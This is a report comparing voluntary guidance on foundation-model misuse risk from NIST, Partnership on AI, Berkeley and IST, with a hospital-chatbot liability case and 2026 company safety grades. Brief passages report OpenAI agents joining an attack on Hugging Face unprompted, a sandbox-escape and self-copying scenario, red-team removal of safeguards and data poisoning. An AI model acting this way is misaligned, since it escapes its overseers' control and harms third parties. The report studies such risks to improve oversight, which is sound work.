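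IST also warned that AI agents will make it harder to say who is liable, because the link between what a deployer intended and what happens weakens as one automated decision feeds into the next. It drafted a new practice, 6.6, under which developers would record which misuse they caught, which they missed at first and why safeguards failed. They would then update their methods and share the lessons with others in the value chain. This practice is probably the most valuable of the requests, since it would produce the evidence that IST's own list lacks.

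Because the guidelines are voluntary, IST added a business case for following them. It cited the consultancy Bain, which reported that organisations with an effective approach to responsible AI got twice the profit impact from their AI work. That is weak support for any particular safeguard, because well-run companies may be better at both responsible AI and profiting from AI.

### Where the guidelines stand

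More than 70 experts commented on NIST's first draft. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the main changes in the second draft: new appendices on testing, cybersecurity, and chemical and biological misuse, more emphasis on marginal risk, and more guidance for open models and for organisations other than the developer. These changes at least partly met some of the requests. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed the wider guidance and the added detail on the life cycle, but asked for five more changes.

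Comments on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version since. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in a tracker of technology rules, lists the end of that consultation as the latest event. NIST's web page was still inviting comments a year after the deadline.

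NIST's priorities have since changed. The US AI Safety Institute, which wrote both drafts, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed the centre's focus areas as the spread of American AI at home and abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and the protection of American AI from adversaries. The last of these could include preventing the theft of weights, but the list did not include guidance to developers on misuse. The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.

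NIST's newer work deals more with what to do once something has gone wrong. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, published in November 2026, reports on a workshop held that May with more than 400 participants and covers misuse among other causes of harm. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency plans to update its general guide to handling computer security incidents and may add a part on misuse and malfunction. It also plans separate voluntary principles for when highly capable agents go beyond their intended task during training or testing.

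Participants at the workshop warned that automated attacks and failures may unfold faster than people can respond. If so, developers cannot rely on monitoring that only alerts staff. They will need systems that can cut off an account or stop an agent immediately, and must accept that these will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

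## Sets of practices for developers

A developer with good filters can still release a dangerous model if nobody in the company is responsible for reviewing the test results and blocking the release if necessary. Partnership on AI and the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at Berkeley have each written a guide covering who assesses a model, what they record and how the company decides whether to go ahead. Partnership on AI's guide gives a different list of practices for each kind of model and release. The Berkeley guide gives one set for all large foundation models and marks nine practices as the minimum.

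### Three tiers and four kinds of release

Partnership on AI published its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* in 2023 and expanded it in 2024. More than 40 institutions took part, but Partnership on AI cautions that the text does not represent the views of any of them. Helping to write the guidance did not commit a company to following it.

A developer using the guidance makes two choices, one of which is the model's capability tier. *Specialised narrow-purpose* models, such as music generators, do a well-defined task and have little potential for harm elsewhere. *Advanced narrow and general-purpose* models include chatbots and narrow models that could do serious damage, such as those that imitate voices or work with biological data. *Paradigm-shifting or frontier* models go well beyond the current state of the art. The guidance advises developers who are unsure to pick the higher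 tier.

The other choice is the type of release. *Open access* means publishing at least the weights. *Restricted access* means offering the model only through an API or a hosted service. *Closed development* means keeping the model inside the company, apart from limited outside testing. A *research release* demonstrates an idea and would need much more work before anyone could sell it.

The developer then gets a list drawn from 22 possible guidelines. Each guideline has baseline practices, recommended practices that go further, or both. The table gives the number of guidelines for each combination.

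| Model tier | Open access | Restricted access | Closed development | Research release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | 10 | 11 | 5 | 8 |
| Advanced | 19 | 19 | 5 | 10 |
| Frontier | No list | 22 | 8 | 13 |

Five guidelines appear in every list: look for new risks, check security, set up risk management, test the model internally and treat data workers fairly.

Partnership on AI describes its guidance as growing with a model's capability and availability. The number of recommended practices mostly rises with capability, but it does not rise when a developer publishes a model's weights instead of offering access through an API, because publishing rules out some of the measures the developer could otherwise take. The number of practices is therefore a poor guide to how risky a release is.

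Partnership on AI's lists of practices for closed development now look too short. The list for frontier models includes red teaming and starting at a small scale, but not outside evaluation, monitoring or incident reporting. In July 2026 an internal OpenAI model took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so a model can need all three before any customer has used it. The 2024 expansion of its guidance does include a separate checklist for frontier models that a company builds into its own products.

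The tiers have also become dated. In 2023 Partnership on AI placed GPT-4 in the advanced tier and named no existing model as frontier. Its website asks developers whether any of four signs of a frontier model applies. One is that the model can carry out commands or act directly in the world, which by late 2026 would put a modest assistant that books train tickets in the frontier tier. Another is that the model is significantly more capable than the current state of the art, so a model can leave the tier because other models have improved.

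### What changes between two of the lists

The table below compares the list for a frontier model behind an API with the list for an advanced model whose weights anyone can download. The practices shown are baseline unless marked otherwise.

| Matter | Frontier, restricted access | Advanced, open access |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Forecast the model's abilities, start small and write a "pre-systems card" | No guideline on either |
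| Effects on jobs | Assess and disclose severe risks to the labour market | No guideline |
| Outside evaluators | Enough access, computing power and time | Controlled access |
| Independence of red teamers | Baseline | Recommended |
| Outside inspection of the model and its data | Baseline | Recommended |
| Tests of the safeguards | Check regularly that they resist jailbreaks | Try before release to remove them, for example by fine-tuning |
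| Limits on use | Terms of use, identity checks, usage limits and filters | A licence, and safety features that are hard to remove |
| Monitoring | Watch how the deployed model performs and how people misuse it | Read what users report on forums and sites such as GitHub |
| Withdrawal | Restrict, suspend or retire the model | Stop hosting it or change the licence |

These two lists differ in both the model's tier and the type of release. A third list, for an advanced model behind an API, has the same 19 guidelines as the list for an advanced model with open weights. The three extra guidelines and the stricter rules on outsiders are therefore due to the higher tier, while the differences in limits, monitoring and withdrawal are due to the type of release.

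The pre-systems card is the most demanding addition. Before research begins, the developer uses it to set out how it plans to gather data, test the model and manage the risks. Partnership on AI also recommends a written "safety case", an argument for why the model is safe enough to develop. A written plan, like a threshold set early, makes it harder for the developer to drop an awkward test later. But the developer gives the card to a regulator only where the law requires it, and showing it to independent experts is recommended but not part of the baseline.

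Partnership on AI recommends that every developer that releases a model publish its "key ingredients", such as its size, its architecture and the computing power that went into it. Developers of frontier models may withhold these details where publishing them carries enough risk of harm. This exception makes sense for details that would help someone build a weapon, but it is easy to abuse because the developer decides when it applies.

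### The 2024 checklist for open models

The open-release checklist in Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* groups its 15 measures by aim instead of keeping the order of the website's list. Ten aim to prevent misuse, two to detect it and three to respond to it. The emphasis on prevention suits open weights, since a developer can do little once people have their own copies. Developers have a main role in 12 of the measures, and the other three are for adapters, hosting services and application developers.

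The checklist describes the limits of its measures more openly than most. A licence that bans harmful uses is hard to enforce once people share the model outside the developer's control, and it may push users towards models with fewer restrictions, which could reduce investment in the safest ones. Nobody could yet build a watermark into a language model's weights, and a user who runs the model can leave out a watermarking step added afterwards. Before release, testers can fine-tune a model to behave as badly as possible, but they may still miss ways of misusing it. Developers who read these caveats are less likely to treat a completed checklist as proof of safety.

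The checklist is also narrower than the website's list of 19. It has no measures on data workers' pay, human rights assessments or environmental impact. A developer who used only the checklist would address misuse but miss several harms that Partnership on AI had listed a year earlier.

### Open release of frontier models

Partnership on AI gives no list of practices for frontier models with open weights, but it advises developers to "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access" until they are confident in how they manage the risks. Open release may become viable later, as practices mature and if developers can demonstrate adequate safeguards.

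This recommendation to wait has no test for when the waiting should end. A developer whose model has spent six months behind an API without incident could claim that it has met the condition. It might not even need to make that claim, because once rivals catch up, the model may count as advanced, and the list of 19 does not advise holding back.

Moving down a tier is reasonable if an equally capable model can already be downloaded, but it is a loophole if all rival models are closed.

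### The Berkeley profile

Barrett and colleagues wrote their profile for anyone developing a large, state-of-the-art foundation model, whatever the organisation's size. It covers open-weight models, research projects and models used only inside a company, because anyone with access to a model might misuse it. Companies that build products on such models can use parts of the profile with little effort, but a bank or hospital would need further guidance for its own sector.

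The profile follows the four functions of NIST's framework:

- **Govern** covers responsibilities. For example, a developer should take on a test itself if it has much better information or skills for the job than its customers do.
- **Map** covers finding risks in context. A developer might ask whether one fault in its model could affect many hospitals at once.
- **Measure** covers testing, and keeping track of what nobody can test yet. Someone may have poisoned the training data to plant a hidden weakness, for instance, and the developer should keep that risk on its list even if it has no way to measure it.
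- **Manage** covers decisions and controls, such as training and testing a small version of a model before paying for a larger one.

Barrett and colleagues single out nine minimum practices. The table uses a hypothetical developer as its example. The developer sells API access to a code-writing model and is deciding whether to publish the weights.

| Function | Minimum practice | What the developer does |
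|---|---|---|
| Map | Identify foreseeable uses, misuses and impacts | Lists ordinary programming, but also ransomware |
| Map | Identify possible severe or catastrophic harm | Notes that power companies might all install code with the same flaw |
| Map | Set limits that rule out unacceptable risks | Decides not to publish if the model lets a novice break into a typical company's network |
| Govern | Take on the tasks it is best placed to do | Runs the tests itself, because its customers do not have the weights |
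| Measure | Use red teams | Fine-tunes a copy until it stops refusing; a novice using the copy breaks into three of ten practice networks |
| Measure | Track important risks that nobody can yet measure | Records that it cannot rule out a hidden weakness from poisoned data |
| Manage | Apply controls throughout the model's life | Keeps the model behind the API and tightens the filters |
| Govern | Report risks to the people they concern | Tells customers and publishes a summary, leaving out details that would help attackers |
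| Manage | Check all of these before each go/no-go decision | Does not publish the weights |

The red team's result stops the release only because of the limit the developer had set. If the developer had decided to hold back only a model that could break into networks with no human help, the same three break-ins would not have stopped the release. Barrett and colleagues want every developer to have limits but let each choose their level, although some of the Berkeley researchers have since proposed limits for intolerable risks.

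A copy of the model without safeguards broke in three times, so customers' safety now depends on the filters, and the developer has to test them before it continues selling API access. This is why the practices apply to each major stage of development and release, not only to the launch. Barrett and colleagues also want the developer to record which controls it considered and why it chose the ones it did, and to publish much of that record.

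Barrett and colleagues are more specific about open weights than Partnership on AI. They say a developer should first offer the model in a closed or controlled form, and publish the weights only if no substantial harm has emerged over a long enough period and the developer is confident enough in its handling of the risks. They recommend the longest and deepest testing for the most capable models, and doubt that a developer could easily become confident enough to publish the weights of those models.

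They argue that such a rule would keep most of the benefits of openness, because developers could still share documentation, let outsiders evaluate the model and publish the weights of smaller models. This is convincing for ordinary scrutiny, but less so for research into how the most capable models produce their answers, which usually requires the weights or unusually deep access.

### Trying the profile on real models

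In 2023 Barrett and colleagues applied the first version of the profile to four models that were already in use: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. They rated how far each developer had followed each practice as high, medium or low, or "unclear" where they found too little information. They gave detailed reasons for every rating. With version 1.1, they separately published a second test on newer models.

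The researchers rated finished models, whereas a developer would use the profile during development. They also relied entirely on public information, so their ratings depend on how much a company disclosed as well as what it did. A company with strict but undisclosed limits could be rated "unclear", and one with a well-written public account could be rated higher than its work deserved.

Barrett and colleagues use the exercise to illustrate what the practices mean for real systems, and it does that well. They did not test whether developers with higher ratings went on to cause less harm, and four models would be too few to find out. Because they graded companies against their own guidance, the exercise shows that outsiders can apply the practices but not that the practices are the right ones.

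### A separate guide for agents

Barrett and colleagues planned to update the profile, perhaps every year. *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*, from CITRIS, a University of California institute involved in the work, calls version 1.1 the "first annual update". No version 1.2 appears to have followed.

The Berkeley centre published a profile for AI agents in February 2026. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), the 67-page profile argues that methods centred on the model cannot deal adequately with systems that make their own decisions. Bay Area Science's *Introducing the Agentic AI Risk Management Profile*, a notice for the launch event, says more mildly that agents share many risks with other advanced AI but that their independence adds new ones.

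The attack on Hugging Face supports that diagnosis, because nobody had told OpenAI's agents to carry it out. However, the earlier profile already covered models used only inside a company, and its list of severe harms included a system that escapes a sandbox and copies itself to another computer. A developer that followed the profile in 2025 would have had a reason to ask whether its test environment could contain the model, though asking would not have made the environment secure.

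### How the guides compare

Partnership on AI's guidance suits a wider range of developers than the Berkeley profile, which does not cover small, narrow models. A small company with a music model, for example, can find a list of 10 or 11 guidelines that fits it. Partnership on AI is also more concrete about some present harms. It recommends that developers pay data workers above the local living wage, or hire suppliers that do, and let workers opt out of tasks.

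Barrett and colleagues' Berkeley profile is better than Partnership on AI's guidance for deciding whether a powerful model should go ahead, because it requires the developer to write down what result would count as failure. It doesn't define that result itself. Partnership on AI's guidance asks developers to test their models, keep records and adapt their plans to what they find, but it doesn't define failure either. Its closest equivalent to the profile's requirement is the safety case, which is optional and only for frontier models.

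Both guides allow for a decision not to release a model. In ten of its 11 lists, Partnership on AI recommends that developers set rules that cover when to withhold a model. Barrett and colleagues go further by setting a condition for publishing weights and using NIST's rule about stopping when risks are unacceptable. The developer applies these rules to its own model, and neither guide gives an outsider the power to overrule the developer's decision.

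The two groups largely agree about open release of frontier models, but they did not reach that view independently. Anthony Barrett, the Berkeley profile's lead author, sat on Partnership on AI's working group, and he and his colleagues cite Partnership on AI's advice in support of their own. Partnership on AI in turn refers developers to a draft of the profile for help with security.

### Whether long checklists reward paperwork

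A common complaint about such guidance is that a company can follow most of it by writing documents. *Mapping your AI risk landscape*, an article by the compliance company Speeki, warns against treating the search for risks as a "box-ticking exercise". Speeki has services to sell and gives no figures on how often this happens, but the wording of the guides makes the worry reasonable. In Partnership on AI's list for frontier models with restricted access, nine of the 22 guidelines include a baseline practice that begins with the word "establish", usually followed by a process or policy. A company can establish a process for assessing effects on human rights and carry out the assessment without changing its model.

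Long lists of guidelines make practices of unequal importance look equal. Partnership on AI does not score developers, but if someone scored them by the share of its 22 guidelines they followed, a company that skipped only outside evaluation would get 95%. A company that did outside evaluation well but neglected two minor guidelines would score lower. Long lists also create paperwork, which a large company can hire people to do, while a university group with five researchers may have to take the hours from testing.

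A list of practices makes omissions visible. If a company publishes 100 pages about the tests it ran but never sets a limit on acceptable risk, few readers will notice without such a list. Readers who check the document against the nine Berkeley practices can see the gap and record it with the "unclear" rating. A fixed list also lets outsiders compare one company with another, or with itself a year earlier.

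If a company publishes enough information, outsiders can check whether it follows a practice, but they can tell much less about how well it does so. For example, they can see that a red team existed, but may not learn that it had only two days and no access to the model's tools. The Berkeley researchers' short list of minimum practices helps because it puts the limits and the go/no-go decision ahead of less important paperwork.

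Developers could make any of these lists harder to satisfy only on paper by stating, before each test, which result would change their plans. The invented developer did this when it ruled out helping a novice break into a network. If it had promised only to "assess cyber risks", it could have run the same test, written a report and published the weights whatever the result.

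## What adapters, hosting services and deployers are asked to do

For open models, Partnership on AI wants duties spread across several organisations, because each can see and change different things. A developer can change the training data but not a hospital's staffing. Even if it follows every practice on its list, it may not know that someone has retrained its model to give medical advice, or that a hospital is using the result with patients. An adapter, which modifies a released model, knows what it trained the model to do. A hosting service can remove a model from its site but can't see what people do with copies they have already downloaded. A deployer can see who uses the product and what happens to them, but often knows little about how the model was tested.

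Partnership on AI extended its guidance beyond developers after public comments raised the role of others in the supply chain. The workshop behind its work on open models included 50 experts from industry, universities and civil society, according to *Balancing Safety and Accessibility for Open Foundation Models*. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, co-hosted the workshop. It was helping to write duties that would apply to itself, because it hosts some 1.6 million repositories (project folders) of open-source AI components, according to its *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* (2024).

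### Three roles besides the developer's

After the workshop, Srikumar and colleagues assigned each of their 15 measures to one or more main actors, and often to a supporting one. The table shows what they ask of the three roles that come after the developer.

| Role | Prevent harm | Detect harm | Respond to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Add safeguards for the intended use, keep the developer's safeguards working, check new training data and test the changed model | Help with monitoring and incident reports | Help set rules for withdrawing a model |
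| Hosting service | Moderate the models on its site and review their documentation | Monitor models that it runs itself, follow up complaints about the rest and offer a reporting channel | Suspend accounts, make harmful models harder to find, stop hosting them and publish figures on misuse |
| Application developer | Add filters that suit the product and tell people when AI made the content | Monitor how people use the product and take their reports | Warn or suspend abusers and publish figures on violations |

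For example, an adapter that turns a general model into a tutor for children could filter out sexual content, have people rate the model's answers during further training, and keep testing whether it treats some pupils worse than others. Srikumar and colleagues acknowledge that a small organisation may struggle to pay for this.

Adapters have a main role in only one of the 15 measures, which they share with application developers, and a supporting role in seven. That seems too little responsibility for organisations that can undo a developer's safety training, even by accident. Srikumar and colleagues call this division of roles an initial consensus, and expect adapters to need closer attention as their part of the industry matures.

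The duties of a hosting service depend on what it offers. A service that runs a model on its own servers can monitor use much as the developer of a closed model does, while one that only offers downloads has to rely on complaints. It can also penalise people who upload models more easily than people who download them, because uploaders need accounts.

A host could review a model's documentation and evidence of testing before allowing the upload. Srikumar and colleagues warn that reviews would slow down the many small revisions that developers of open models often publish, and that a host that approves each upload may start to look like a publisher rather than a neutral platform. They suggest reviewing only models that meet certain criteria. A model offered for medical use would be a sensible candidate. However, a reviewer who reads only documents will notice missing tests more easily than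 false results.

Application developers, who can see the conversations in their own product, have a main role in six measures. Srikumar and colleagues think that using an open model probably adds little to the risk of bias or misuse in the finished product, so application developers need similar safeguards whether they build on an open or a closed model.

They also distinguish misuse, where someone intends harm, from reckless use, where someone is misguided or uninformed. A licence that forbids harmful uses does not prevent reckless use by a well-meaning hospital that misunderstands what its chatbot can do. Clear documentation might help if the staff read it.

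### Lessons from failures in other industries

IST has approached the same problem through compliance failure, one of the six risks in its matrix. In *Navigating AI Compliance, Part 1*, Tkeshelashvili and Saade (2024) define this as a failure to follow laws, government guidance, international norms, technical standards, voluntary commitments or an organisation's own policies. They examined 11 failures in other industries, three of which were still under inquiry at the time, and found three types of failure.

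*Institutional failure* means that an organisation's leaders do not commit to following the rules, set the necessary policies or give anyone the authority to apply them. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, had no board of directors to check its chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried. He spent customers' money on investments, donations and himself.

In a *procedural failure*, the organisation has a policy, but its working procedures or staff training do not match it. One of IST's examples is the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear disaster, where staff violated safety procedures and the reactor's shutdown system had a known fault that no one had corrected.

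*Performance failure* means that an employee does not follow an established process or an automated system does not work as intended. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled more than 7,000 flights in five days.

Tkeshelashvili and Saade accept that the types overlap, and their own examples are hard to distinguish. CrowdStrike had apparently checked that update less rigorously than others, which sounds procedural. International nuclear experts blamed Chernobyl on a "deficient safety culture", which sounds institutional. The label matters because it can determine whether the board or the individual operator is responsible for the remedy.

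The choice of cases also limits what readers can learn from them. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2024), Tkeshelashvili explained that she and Saade picked some of them because they were well documented and familiar. Every case ended badly, so the selection includes no companies that had the same weaknesses but avoided disaster. FTX was also a fraud, so its collapse is of little use for understanding how an honest company makes mistakes. Nuclear operators and airlines work under detailed rules, but Tkeshelashvili and Saade acknowledge that AI companies in the United States had no such clear point of reference.

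The comparisons work best where the organisations depended on one another in a similar way. A fault at CrowdStrike reached thousands of its customers at once, as a fault in a foundation model could. Boeing's 737 MAX is a closer comparison. Boeing added an automatic flight-control system without adequately explaining it to pilots or regulators, and the American aviation authority left too much of the safety certification to Boeing. Two crashes killed 346 people. A deployer is in a similar position to those pilots if it receives a model that has little documentation and was tested mainly by its developer.

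Tkeshelashvili and Saade also draw a lesson about open and closed AI from the CrowdStrike fault. The fault hit Windows, which gives outside software deep access, but not Apple's more closed system. This comparison is weaker because it concerns what outside software may do inside a computer, which has more to do with how many passwords to give an AI agent than with whether to publish a model's weights.

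### IST's measures and the claim that compliance pays

*Navigating AI Compliance, Part 2* (Tkeshelashvili and Saade, 2025) lists 22 technical and 17 policy measures. The first 19 of the 39 are for "builders", meaning developers. The other 20 are for both builders and "users", meaning organisations that deploy AI.

Their nine headline recommendations link several measures to procedural or performance failures, but none to institutional failures. The table follows those links and uses IST's definitions to place the compliance team, the reviews and the staff training.

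| Type of failure | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Institutional | A compliance team with people from legal, engineering, security and audit; periodic compliance reviews |
| Procedural | Staff training; privacy protection and user consent; security controls; incident reporting |
| Performance | Security controls and fail-safes; safety benchmarks; explanations of a model's outputs; checks for bias |

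The recommendation in the first row is the weakest. A compliance team might catch a careless update, but it would have achieved little at FTX because the person in charge was the problem. Tkeshelashvili and Saade also recommend independent reviews, which could help more if the reviewers can report to someone other than the chief executive.

The 20 shared measures include keeping records of what a system does, monitoring its performance for changes, letting people opt out of automated decisions and planning when to shut the system down. These are sensible, but the list does not divide them between the builder and the deployer, so a hospital and its software supplier could each assume that the other is monitoring the model.

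Tkeshelashvili and Saade give six ways compliance benefits a company. It lowers the risk of fines and lawsuits, gives the company an advantage over competitors, opens up government contracts, attracts skilled staff, keeps customers loyal and reassures investors. In December 2024, four fines for breaking the EU's data protection law came to about €250 million. The US government spent more than $100 billion on information technology in 2023.

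The argument about fines is the most convincing, though it depends on regulators finding the violations. The claim about staff is based on the experience of IST's working group. None of the six reasons includes an estimate of the measures' cost, so they don't show that any particular measure pays for itself. The reasons also hardly apply to an adapter that gives its model away, since it may have no customers, investors or government contracts to lose.

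### Public bodies as buyers

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Foundation models in the public sector* (2023) advises public bodies to ask first whether they need a foundation model, because a narrower AI tool or a person may answer the public's questions better or more cheaply. It also suggests that public bodies become "fast followers", adopting tools that others have already tried.

The institute advises public bodies that decide to use a foundation model to write ethical standards into the tender and the contract, run a small pilot, train their staff and keep monitoring the system after launch. It wants independent audits of every foundation model in the public sector, whether a public body buys or builds it, and wants members of the public to help decide which uses are appropriate. The institute based this advice on a review of published material and two roundtables, at a time when authorised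 use in British government had not gone beyond demonstrations and prototypes.

In the longer review behind that briefing, the Ada Lovelace Institute argues that developers can best deal with many of the risks during training, so buyers should ask, for example, how a developer handled bias, and use their purchasing power to press for improvements. This works only if the supplier wants the contract badly enough, and one local council is unlikely to change how a global company trains its models.

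The institute's later research suggests that many buyers are not ready for this role. Its report *Buying AI* reviewed 16 pieces of guidance, legislation and policy, according to the law firm Capsticks' *Procurement in AI* (2025). Computer Weekly's *Local councils need better support to buy AI responsibly* reports the finding that government guidance gave no clear or comprehensive account of how to buy AI in the public interest. Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank calls for taskforce to tackle “significant” challenges facing public sector AI* describes a second report, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Spending wisely* (2024), which examined local government procurement and called for a national taskforce to redesign it.

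The Local Government Association's *Responsibly buying AI* cites the second report and gives councils questions to ask about equality and data protection. It says staff also need help writing contract clauses that let them track a product's actual impact. These clauses may be more useful than the questions, because a supplier can answer every question honestly and still sell a product that fails in use.

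How the buyer measures impact also matters. A more recent briefing from the institute warned that claims about AI's productivity often overlook the quality of the service, the wellbeing of workers and the cost of introducing the system, according to Digital Watch's *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute’s findings*. For example, a hospital that measures only the time its chatbot saves could record a success even if the chatbot gives patients bad advice.

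### A hospital chatbot gives dangerous advice

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a general language model. A university group fine-tunes it on medical textbooks and exam questions and uploads the result to a hosting service. A software firm downloads that version and builds a chatbot, which a hospital buys to answer questions from patients who have gone home after surgery. One patient asks what to take for back pain but does not mention that she takes warfarin, which prevents blood clots. The chatbot recommends ibuprofen without asking what other drugs she takes, and the combination causes a serious bleed.

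| Party | What it could have known | What it could have done before | What it could do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Fine-tuning can make its model less cautious | State that it had not tested the model for medical advice | Test its next model for this mistake |
| Adapter (the university group) | Exam questions list a patient's medicines, but real patients leave them out | Test the model on incomplete questions and publish the results | Publish a corrected version |
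| Hosting service | The documentation describes no such test | Ask for one, or label the model as untested with patients | Add a warning or remove the old version |
| Application developer (the software firm) | The chatbot would answer patients directly | Make it ask about other medicines, or send drug questions to a pharmacist | Switch off drug advice for all its customers |
| Deployer (the hospital) | Many of its patients take drugs that thin the blood | Have pharmacists test the chatbot, and keep drug questions with staff | Stop the service, contact other patients and report the incident |

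The hospital and the software firm could have prevented this most easily by not letting the chatbot answer questions about drugs. A large enough pilot might have revealed the problem. If the chatbot makes this mistake in one conversation out of 500, a pilot of 200 conversations has about a 33% chance of including at least one case. With 2,000 conversations the chance is about 98%, though a pharmacist would still have to read them and notice the mistake. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends pilots but does not say how large they should be.

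Srikumar and colleagues assign none of their 15 measures to the deployer, so the hospital has no duties on their list. IST's list covers the hospital but doesn't separate its duties from the software firm's. The Ada Lovelace Institute gives the hospital the clearest instructions but relies mainly on contracts, and the chain of contracts stops at the software firm. The firm downloaded the model for free, so the hospital has no payment to withhold from the university group.

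An independent audit could partly make up for this, since an auditor could download the fine-tuned model and test it without anyone's permission.

After the accident, the hospital can tell the software firm, and the firm can tell the university group, which can publish a correction. But nobody has a list of the other organisations that run the old version. Srikumar and colleagues suggest digital "fingerprints" that identify a model, but these help only once someone knows where to look. They also suggest sending anonymised reports to a public database of AI incidents, which would warn those who check it.

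The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a British standard for publishing information about algorithms, could help to fill that gap. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants every public body to use the standard, which covers what tools a body uses and why. If each record also named the underlying model and its version, the university group could find the public hospitals that needed a warning, though not the private clinics.

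### Where the burden should lie

The case for putting most of the burden on developers is that they know their models best and can fix a fault once for everyone who uses the next version. Otherwise, hundreds of hospitals have to repeat the same tests, and many lack the staff. The case for putting it on deployers is that only they know the setting. A developer can't know, for example, which of a hospital's patients take warfarin. Only the deployer can also decide not to use AI for a particular task.

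The dispute over liability is sharper for open models. Some of the Stanford researchers who study marginal risk object to making developers liable for what others do with their models. Open Future's *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* reports that they think this liability is a particular problem for open developers. Their concern is reasonable, since a developer might stop publishing its weights if every accident could lead to a lawsuit. But a complete exemption would give developers little reason to test carefully or admit known faults.

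Discrimination law offers some guidance. Tkeshelashvili and Saade describe a job applicant's case against Workday, whose software screens candidates for employers. In 2024 the judge found nothing in federal anti-discrimination law that distinguishes handing a decision to software from handing it to a person. An organisation therefore can't escape responsibility just because software made the decision. The applicant sued the supplier rather than an employer, so this reasoning can apply to suppliers as well as to the organisations that use their software.

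Each party's responsibility should depend on what it knew and could change, and whoever knows about a danger should have to pass the warning on. In the Boeing crashes, pilots could not make up for a system that nobody had properly explained to them. IST's proposed model cards, short documents that list a model's intended uses, known limits and unsuitable uses, could carry such warnings. A developer that hides a fault should answer for the result, as should a hospital that ignores a clear warning.

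Developers could abuse this rule by declaring every risky use unsuitable while profiting from customers who ignore the label. A disclaimer should therefore count for less when the developer promotes the use or knows it is common.

On this view, the original developer in the hospital case is least responsible, provided its documentation was honest. The university group is more responsible, because it offered the model for medicine without testing it on the kind of question patients ask. The software firm and the hospital are most responsible, because they knew that patients would act on the answers without anyone checking them. The patient should be able to seek compensation from the hospital first, since she can't be expected to work out which of five organisations caused her injury. The hospital can then try to recover its costs from the firm.

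### When the deployed system can act

Errors can do more harm if the hospital replaces its chatbot with an agent that can also order repeat prescriptions, because the agent can act on a wrong answer by placing a wrong order. Tkeshelashvili and Saade advise organisations to decide in advance where an agent brings a real advantage and where a person must approve each action. They also want organisations to record everything the system does and to have an emergency plan that covers when and how to shut it down and how to check that it has stopped.

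The records matter because agents make it harder to determine who is liable, as IST warned NIST. A hospital that does not settle responsibility before launch may find it very difficult to do so after an accident.

The Berkeley centre's 2026 profile argues that assessing the model alone is not enough for agents. If so, a deployer should test its agent with the permissions it will have in use. Two hospitals could use the same model and face very different risks if one agent can only read prescriptions and the other can change them. NIST's planned principles for agents concern training and testing, so they may help developers more than hospitals.

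Human approval can also become a formality. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system even when it is wrong. If a pharmacist has two hours to approve 240 orders prepared by an AI agent, she has 30 seconds for each and will probably accept most of them. The hospital could instead let the agent renew unchanged orders for low-risk drugs and send her the rest. If that left 40 orders, she would have three minutes for each, enough time to notice a high-risk drug such as warfarin.

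## How far developers and governments have adopted the advice

Most of the advice to developers is voluntary, so outsiders have to check whether developers follow it. The broadest check is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that grades the leading AI companies about twice a year. SaferAI's narrower assessment scores companies' written policies for handling catastrophic risks. Neither organisation has yet given any company a good mark.

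### Grades for companies and for their policies

For the index of July 2026, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing. They used 37 indicators and evidence the institute gathered up to 3 June from public material and a survey of the companies. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers can't see how far the experts disagreed.

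In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published their reasoning for all 780 scores. They scored firm promises higher than phrases such as "may consider", and did not count anything outside the policies, such as test results for particular models.

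| Company | Index grade, July 2026 | Grade in December 2025 | SaferAI's score for the company's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 34% |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 20% |
| Meta | D+ | D | 21% |
| Z.ai | D- | D | No published policy |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No published policy |
| xAI | F | D | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F | D | No published policy |
| Mistral | F | Not graded | No published policy |

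The experts gave companies the lowest grades for "existential safety", which covers their plans for keeping control of AI that may become far more capable. Anthropic and OpenAI led with a D+, and six of the nine companies failed. SaferAI scored companies lowest on analysing risk and setting limits on it. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words like "severe" without a measurable condition. Almost none described how they would look for kinds of risk not yet listed.

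A company that copied the best provision any rival had written on each point would score 51%, nearly three times the median of 18%. The gap is widest in governance, where the best provisions together would score 75% and the median is 20%. Banks and nuclear operators have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades, so AI companies could adopt these now. In risk analysis, the best provisions together would score only 28%, which suggests that no company has a good method to copy. A regulator could therefore require the governance practices now, but requiring precise risk limits might only produce bad numbers.

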